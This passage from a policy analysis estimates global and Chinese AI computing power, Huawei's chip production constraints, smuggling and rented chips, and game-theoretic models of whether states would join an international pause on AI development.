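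Neither count includes all the computing power Chinese developers can use. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one researcher tried to add up every source, including chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The sums below compare the researcher's median estimates with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

| Included in the count | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
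|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Also smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Also computing power that Chinese companies use abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row roughly matches Epoch AI's count by ownership, and the second is close to its count by location, so the estimates disagree less than they seem to. The total is still very uncertain, ranging from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk researcher estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models and got nearly the same 2.8 million. But the first researcher would be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten. Smuggling alone could change it considerably, since *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

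The last row shows computing power that a coalition could take away even if China refused to join. About a million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese developers use are outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia. One of the largest sites is in Johor, Malaysia, where the Chinese company ByteDance uses a cluster with Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips, Malaysia could switch them off under a scheme enforced by location, and the United States could do so under one enforced by ownership. If the coalition switched off all the chips that Chinese developers use abroad, those developers would lose more than a third of their computing power. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad may already be removing some of it.

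ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these foreign chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. The delay should matter less when the whole run takes place inside one foreign data center, so losing access to the chips could hurt Chinese training more than ChinaTalk implies.

### How far each coalition could cut

A coalition reduces the world's AI computing power by the share it covers multiplied by the fraction of that share it cuts. If China stays outside, the coalition covers 90 percent, so a 99 percent cut removes about 89 percent of the world total (0.90 × 0.99). The table uses the location estimate and assumes that members can switch off every AI chip on their territory.

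| Outside the pause | World reduction, 90% cut | World reduction, 99% cut | Outsiders' share of what still runs, 90% cut | Outsiders' share of what still runs, 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 81% | 89% | 53% | 92% |
| United States | 25% | 28% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Both | 16% | 18% | 98% | 99.8% |

With China outside, even a 99 percent cut by members would fall just short of Buterin's minimum of a 90 percent cut worldwide. Members would have to shut down all their AI chips to reach it. If China's share is only 5 percent, as in the ownership count, the same 99 percent cut would reduce the world total by 94 percent and easily meet the minimum.

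The two right-hand columns come from a second formula. If outsiders start with a share *s* of the world's computing power and members cut theirs by a fraction *c*, the outsiders' share of what still runs is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)).

If China stays outside the coalition, it keeps its 10 of every 100 units of computing power. A 90 percent cut would reduce the members' 90 units to 9, leaving China with 10 of the remaining 19, or 53 percent. A 99 percent cut would reduce them to 0.9, leaving China with 92 percent. Any cut deeper than about 89 percent, including every cut in Buterin's range, would leave China with more than half.

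A deeper cut would bring the world closer to Buterin's target, but it would also give the country outside the coalition a larger share of the computing power still in use. That is awkward for a coalition led by the United States, which by the location count has about seven times as much computing power as China but would have about 70 percent as much after a 90 percent cut.

If computing power elsewhere is cut by 90 percent, China's share of what remains depends heavily on which estimate of its starting share is used. The choice matters much less if the cut is 99 percent. If China starts with 5 percent of computing power, it ends up with about a third of what remains active after a 90 percent cut and 84 percent after a 99 percent cut. If it starts with 15 percent, the figures are 64 and 95 percent. Washington would therefore need a good estimate of Chinese computing power to judge a 90 percent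 cut, while a 99 percent cut would make China dominant on either estimate.

Without the United States, a coalition could switch off nearly all its AI chips and the world's AI computing power would fall by only 28 percent. That computing power rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If American computing power kept growing at that rate, the world total would recover in about four months. If China also stayed outside and both countries' computing power grew at that rate, it would take about two and a half months. The coalition would therefore need to stop deliveries of new chips as well as switch off its own.

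Even these figures overstate the share that a coalition of middle powers would cover, because they include every country other than the United States and China. Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Europe 2031. A coalition of the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada would leave out Britain, the Gulf states and Malaysia, among others, so its share would probably be well below 18 percent.

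Waiting may not help much. Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 Europe will have slightly more than 5 percent of the world's computing power, measured in gigawatts, and that the other countries outside the United States and China will have about 11 percent. Together they would still have only about 16 percent. If Europe decided in 2026 to build much more, it might reach 15 percent by 2031, with most of the gain coming from the American share. All the middle powers together would then have about a quarter.

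### Why a small share can be enough

A percentage cut shows how much computing power disappears, but not whether the rest could still train a dangerous system. The size of a training run is

chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. The H100's speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days are about 7.8 million seconds. With 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, a developer could therefore carry out

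100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about three-fifths of the computation used in the largest known training run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same chips would need about 145 days to match it and about seven hours to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

Yet 100,000 H100-equivalents are half a percent of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A pause could therefore remove 99 percent of the world's computing power and still leave a country outside it with enough for two clusters of that size.

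China has a site of about this size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects one new building to raise the total to 104,000 in late December 2026 and another to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024 had 100,000, but the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months.

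The formula may understate what such a site could do. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that Epoch AI uses to compare chips. Major AI developers now use this format widely for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A developer who could train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, with the same utilization, would get about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the same 90 days.

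A non-party may also need much more than one such cluster. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. On that trend, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although developers have not published the figures that would confirm this. To finish a run of that size in 90 days at the same utilization, a developer would need about 1.6 million H100s. China could do this only by training a single model on most of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in the country.

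A developer also needs chips for the experiments that come before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That year, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A non-party that already had good methods could skip some of this work, but one that had to find its own would need far more computing power than the formula gives.

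A tenth of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI used for all its work. So if China stayed outside the coalition and gave most of its chips to a single company, that company would have roughly the computing power OpenAI had then. Its chips would be weaker, and China's other AI companies and ordinary users would have very little computing power left. That seems a plausible choice for a government that believed it had a year or two to take the lead.

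The five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division) used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was probably less than half of all the computing power in operation. The rest probably went to many other purposes, including recommending videos, generating images and running smaller models, and some of that work was at Google and Meta. A pause without the United States therefore looks even weaker, because most of the cut would probably fall on such work in member countries, while all five developers could continue in the United States.

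Counting chips in H100-equivalents also leaves out differences in memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20, which it sold to China until April 2025, with little arithmetic power but very fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s and counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model. If China stayed outside the pause, it could therefore run more copies of its AI systems than its share of computing power suggests. This would matter if the danger came from large numbers of AI agents rather than from a new training run.

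### Older chips without a module

All these calculations assume that members can stop every AI chip they have. But when an authorization scheme begins, most of the chips in their data centers will not contain the module, so signing bodies will have no way to stop them.

Growth would quickly shrink the share of computing power that comes from older chips without the module. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued and chipmakers added the module to every new chip, the older chips would supply about 30 percent of the total after one year (1/3.3) and about 9 percent after two.

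Almost all the computing power behind leading AI models comes from one foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so members could require the module in most new chips there. They could not require it in the chips China makes for itself.

Coverage is then the members' share of the world's computing power multiplied by the fraction of it that has the module. With China outside, that would be 90 percent × 70 percent, or 63 percent, after one year. Cutting the covered computing power by 99 percent would reduce the world total by about 62 percent, compared with 89 percent if all the members' computing power had the module. After two years, the reduction would be about 81 percent. These figures assume that computing power grows equally fast everywhere.

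According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its most recent rate, chips added from now on will make up only 62 percent of it after one year and 85 percent after two.

Older chips also remain in use as their share of the total falls, so the falling share can make progress look greater than it is. Epoch AI thinks many of the chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. If the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, enough for 500 clusters of 100,000. If every chip made after that had the module, a pause two years later could stop all the new ones, but the world would still have as much AI computing power as at the end of 2026, apart from breakdowns and retirements.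 Developers would also have two more years of algorithmic improvements.

Members could use cruder methods to control the older chips on their own territory. They could move the chips into monitored data centers, as MIRI proposes, and disconnect the power when a pause began. They could add offline licensing through a firmware update, although owners could probably bypass it. They could also buy the chips and destroy them, which would be expensive but would prevent owners from selling them to a country outside the pause. None of these methods would work on older chips in countries that hadn't joined, so without the United States, nearly three-quarters of the world's older computing power would be out of reach.

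The timing of the hardware could make the problem worse. On the estimates that Ansari cites, a secure module might not be ready until the end of 2030, even if work began now. Europe 2031 expects growth in the world's AI data center capacity to slow to about 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because ASML cannot make EUV machines fast enough. If chipmakers introduced the module then, only a fifth of capacity would be new after one year, and older chips would still make up more than a tenth of it a decade later. (This is capacity in gigawatts. Computing power would turn over somewhat faster, because new chips do more work with the same electricity.)

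## How many AI chips China can make for itself

If China stayed outside a pause, its factories could keep making AI chips without the module while members switched off their chips. China's share of the world's computing power would then keep rising, and how fast it rose would depend mostly on Huawei. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and produces about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers add each year.

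### Huawei's output in 2026

In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI's median estimate was that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's equal about 23 million. Huawei is therefore producing less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei.

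Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design AI chips. If they and smaller firms make the remaining fifth of China's output, the national total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI reached its figure by adding up the memory available to Huawei, because it thinks memory limits production more than processors do. The last column below shows the number of chips multiplied by each model's rated speed. The total is slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.

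| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of this computing power depends on foreign memory. The most numerous chip, the 950PR, is also poorly suited to training. Huawei designed it for the stage at which a trained model processes a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data to and from memory.

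Rated speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier. The 910C's rated speed is about 76 percent of an H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well, according to McGuire.

### The memory shortage

The United States announced export controls on high-bandwidth memory on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of the memory to China that month. China obtained about 13 million foreign stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

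After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers expand.

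In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure. They also expected this to cap Huawei's production at about 300,000 chips unless more foreign memory arrived, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei built the 950PR around slower memory, and Epoch AI now expects Chinese memory of both kinds to support nearly a million chips. A shortage of the best memory seems to limit how many chips China can make for training much more than how many it can make in total.

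### Printing circuits without EUV machines

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the processors and had the capacity to make far more. Patel and colleagues estimated that, with enough memory, Huawei could have produced over five million 910Cs in 2026, or about 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

SMIC's bigger problem is quality. Without EUV machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older DUV machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further this decade than a five-nanometer-class process, which TSMC has already surpassed.

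The older method also wastes more silicon. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than half of SMIC's seven-nanometer chips worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's. The share that works, called the yield, falls exponentially with the area of the die (a single piece of silicon). If defects are scattered at random with density *D*, the yield for a die of area *A* is

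yield = *e*^(−*DA*).

In Epoch AI's example, a phone processor of 137 square millimeters has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimeters would have a yield of only 12 percent. The Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, which would have a yield of about 18 percent. Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimeters for the Ascend 950, which would raise the yield to about 35 percent. The smaller dies probably explain why the 950 has less computing power than the 910C.

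China is trying to build its own lithography machines. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype of one component, an EUV light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. The prototype's output is 15 watts, and it is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their export controls are pointless.

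China is further along with older lithography. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. At that rate, China would need 20 years to replace 100 of its several hundred imported immersion machines, so it would remain vulnerable if a coalition stopped ASML from servicing them.

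### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's projections depend mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get.

| Year and memory supply | Huawei's yearly output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
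| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 case is a rough calculation that assumes China makes 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, and that Huawei keeps doubling the speed of its chips with each generation.

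If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it would have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, because its chips would improve faster than Huawei's. More memory alone would therefore do less to close the gap over time.

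Huawei's answer is LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of processor circuits. The layers would still use SMIC's older process, but the chip would fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is trying this first on phone chips and reports a 54 percent increase in density. AI chips are much harder to stack, partly because they give off far more heat. A stack also works only if every layer does, so with a yield of 12 percent per die, only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks would have two good dies, even before any bonding failures. Huawei plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, but Nvidia may be stacking much denser circuits as early as 2028.

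Export controls do not cover most of the equipment for bonding the layers together. Two of the main suppliers, Besi and EV Group, are Dutch and Austrian, so a coalition that included the European Union could restrict their sales. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter, which suggests that the coalition would have to act soon.

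The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei got through smuggling by treating unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as a sign of illegal sales, and it describes the result as highly speculative. For 2028, it had to guess the memory and speed of an Nvidia chip that may still change. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

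### Whether China could catch up sooner

In December 2025, McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, published a median forecast that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026 and two million in 2027. McGuire's aggressive forecast was double that in both years. It assumed that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate McGuire cited and four times the US government's. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 that year, and its figure for 2026 is 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two forecasts.

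Forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would make, but this has mattered less because Nvidia's output has grown so quickly. Even in McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei's output is about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027.

Rhodium Group takes the possibility of faster growth more seriously. In its fast-growth scenario, the United States has only three to five times as much computing power as China in 2030. The scenario covers all the computing power available to each country, so it is not directly comparable with one company's yearly output. But for that scenario to come true, Chinese chipmaking would have to grow much more than Epoch AI expects by 2028.

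Huawei may also improve its chips faster than planned. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that the company presented an accelerated schedule in September. If a new design doubled the computing power Huawei got from each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, and SMIC could make the larger processors, Huawei's output using Chinese memory would rise from 1 to about 2 percent of Nvidia's. China would probably need a breakthrough in lithography or a great deal of foreign memory to catch up this decade.

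### Smuggled and rented chips

China has also acquired computing power by smuggling Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power in China. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legal supply chains, then adjusts for false reports, failed deliveries and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each is likely to sell. They gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 percent, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

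Two alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the reported total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations. If the allegations are broadly right, a coalition could learn a lot by checking a few very large buyers, although small shipments are less likely to appear in the data.

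An authorization scheme would make smuggled processors less useful. A new Nvidia chip with a module would stop working during a pause wherever it was, unless its owner could defeat the module. Smuggled memory would be a bigger problem, because Huawei could combine it with a processor that had no module.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that providers do not publish the amount. At least one leading developer, Moonshot, depends heavily on these rentals. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through foreign data centers and that those chips were vital to training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

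The American rule of November 2026 gives existing data centers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. According to a November 2026 report by the South Korean news site iNews24, the rule applies when one data center or several linked ones provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip capacity. That is about 760 H100s. A company could still serve its users from smaller, unconnected clusters rented in many places, but it would struggle to train a leading model on them.

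### What Huawei's chips are doing now

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are operating at the site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. Vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans helped show which buildings were running.

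Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China does not seem to lack buildings or electricity. It has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold, so Huawei's chips must be spread over many places. A government that wanted one very large training run could bring more of them together, though moving and connecting them would take time.

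DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. That would be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. An earlier attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

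Other Chinese developers have had more success. Huawei says it did all the pretraining for openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on Ascend 910Bs (Open Source For You, *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code*, 2026). A team that included Huawei used 910Cs for the later stages of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OODA Loop, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

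These are mostly the developers' own accounts, and they do not show how much time or computing power failures wasted. Still, they make it hard to argue that China could not train a large model without Nvidia. Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, but a government that saw a pause abroad as a chance to take the lead might accept slower and more expensive training.

### Small beside Nvidia, large beside a training run

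Comparing China's chip output with Nvidia's is a good way to measure China's progress before a pause, but a poor way during one. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China has a tenth of them, a 99 percent cut everywhere else would leave the coalition with about 450,000. Huawei's 2026 production alone is almost twice that.

It is also large compared with what a training run needs. The next table assumes that a developer uses 40 percent of the chips' top speed, as in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s. It leaves out the 950PR because of its slow memory. The last column uses the earlier rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier run at the end of 2026.

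| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Time to match Grok 4's training run | Time to match a frontier run at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| All Huawei's 2026 chips with HBM | 490,000 | 1 month | 10 months |
| One year's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM | 1 million | 2 weeks | 5 months |

Real runs on Huawei's chips would probably take longer, since few developers have experience with them at this scale. Even so, Huawei's 2026 chips could match a frontier run within a one-year pause if they had foreign memory, whereas without it they could not do so within a two-year pause.

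However, China could match a frontier run without new chips. The roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in the country could do it in about three months if one developer had nearly all of them, so cutting off China's supplies on the first day of a pause would not prevent it. A cutoff would do more to limit later, larger runs. Two years of production at the 2028 rate would bring China's total to about 3.8 million, and a run five times larger would then occupy all of them for about six months.

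The balance could be quite different if secure modules are not ready until the end of 2030. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would by then be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide in total by the end of 2025. Chinese chips do not need a signature to run, and a coalition could no longer count on scarcity to limit their use.

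Other countries outside the pause could not expect many chips from China soon. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

The projections for China also assume that today's export controls stay in place. If the United States stayed out of the pause, it would probably keep its controls, since it would want to stay ahead of China. But South Korea would also have to keep restricting memory sales, the Netherlands sales of lithography machines, and Taiwan chip manufacturing for China. Chinese front companies have found gaps in the controls before. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 in violation of American controls.

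Memory is the most urgent of these supplies to control. During the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its export controls on high-bandwidth memory, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. China might make the same request a condition of joining a pause. The seven million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 were enough for about 860,000 Ascend 910Cs, so even one month of unrestricted sales could give China more chips suitable for training than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

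## Why states join, stay out or leave

A government that asks for memory chips in return for joining a pause is weighing what membership would give it against what it would give up. A simple rule sets out the comparison. A state should join if

*T* + *M* + Δ*r* × *L* > *G*,

where *T* is the trade it would lose by staying out, *M* is the benefits of membership, Δ*r* is the fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe that its own joining causes, *L* is what a catastrophe would cost it, and *G* is what it expects to gain by racing.

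The risk term measures only how much the state's own decision changes the risk. A small country may think AI is extremely dangerous and still put this term near zero, because the danger would be about the same whether or not it signed.

### Three states, with numbers

The figures below are invented and are given as percentages of one year's GDP. A catastrophe costs each state 20 years of output, or 2,000 percent. The great power thinks racing would raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points and values a win at three years of output, or 300 percent, so its gain from racing is 90 percent. The chipmaking state does not race, and its gain comes from selling to countries that do and from staying on good terms with the one that protects it.

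| | Small state | Chipmaking state | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade loss from staying out | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefits of membership | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in risk from its joining | None | 0.1 points | 5 points |
| Value of that fall | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Gain from racing | 0.1 | 5 | 90 |
| Net gain from joining | 2.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

All three states join, but only the small state would join because of the trade loss alone. The penalties that middle powers propose would work well on similar countries. The chipmaking state joins by a narrow margin and would stay out if it ignored its own effect on the risk.

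For the great power, trade and membership are together worth 3.5, while racing is worth 90. It has the most to gain from racing, but it also has the most effect on the risk because its own developers are at the frontier. It breaks even if its joining lowers the risk by 4.3 points. If it believes its joining would lower the risk by only one point, joining is worth 66.5 less than racing, and no plausible tariff would make up the difference. Two governments with the same chips and the same trade could therefore make opposite decisions because one fears AI more.

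A government's decision also depends on how large it believes the loss from a catastrophe would be. If it put the loss at 100 years of output instead of 20, it would join for a reduction in risk of less than one percentage point.

### What the rival does

How much a state lowers the risk by joining also depends on whether the other great power joins. If the United States stops and China continues, China may build the same dangerous system a little later. The United States could reasonably think that joining would lower the risk by five points if China joined and by one point if China did not. Given the numbers above, it would join in the first case and race in the second.

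Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma that josefely describes, each would race even if it expected the other to hold back.

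One argument is that the reasons for racing are also reasons to stop. A nuclear power would have a motive to attack the data centers before developers finished a system that could defeat it. Losing control of such a system would be ruinous, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government.

Mistrust can still lead to a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it goes ahead. An agreement would have to lower the perceived chance that China will build it. If inspections could bring that below 10 percent, the United States would do better to stop.

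Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe has to be before a country pauses. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and measure the cost of one against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. For two equally capable countries, a winner that takes everything and moderate uncertainty about the outcome, their formulas give these thresholds:

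- Each country pauses if its rival also pauses once a catastrophe costs more than about 0.8.
- Each pauses even if its rival races once a catastrophe costs more than about 2.2.

Between these values, both countries might pause or both might race, depending on what each expects of the other. The more likely the leader is to win, the harder it is to persuade the laggard to pause. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both behave alike, it will match a pause however harmful a catastrophe would be. The laggard will match one only if that harm is above about 1.6, because the leader's pause is its best opportunity to overtake. This is a reason to doubt that being behind would lead China to join first.

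These thresholds are probably too low for a soft pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses can still win, and a rival that races gains only the speed that comes from doing less safety work. A country that switched off nearly all its AI chips would fall much further behind.

### Barrett's small coalitions

Even without a race, countries struggle to prevent a common harm together because each would like the others to do the work, which economists call free riding, and no world government can make them keep a promise. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied treaties that hold together only because each member prefers staying to leaving. He found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

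The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each country benefits from the total amount of pollution that all of them prevent, but pays only for its own share. Its net benefit is

*wQ* − *cq*²/2,

where *Q* is the total reduction, *q* is the country's own, and *w* and *c* set the size of the benefits and costs. Treaty members choose the reduction that is best for them as a group, while outsiders consider only themselves. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

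| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The treaty stops growing at three members because a fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and already gets 6,200 outside. The three achieve only about 12 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. If one leaves, the other two can punish it only by cutting their own pollution less, and one departure barely changes how much it is best for them to cut, so the punishment is mild. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty can attract every country, but when there are many countries this happens only if full cooperation would add very little to what they would do anyway.

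The model fits AI in two respects. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits every country, including those that do nothing to reduce it, and nobody can force the United States or China to honor a treaty. The model predicts a small coalition, which is less discouraging for AI than for pollution. If only two countries matter, it predicts that both will sign. A stable treaty of three countries could include every country with a frontier developer.

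Barrett's model fits a pause less well in how countries' efforts combine. In the model, preventing a ton of pollution helps equally wherever it happens, whereas ten countries may pause and achieve almost nothing if the leading country continues. Punishing a departure is also different, because members that responded by relaxing their own limits would restart the race and add to the danger they had joined to avoid.

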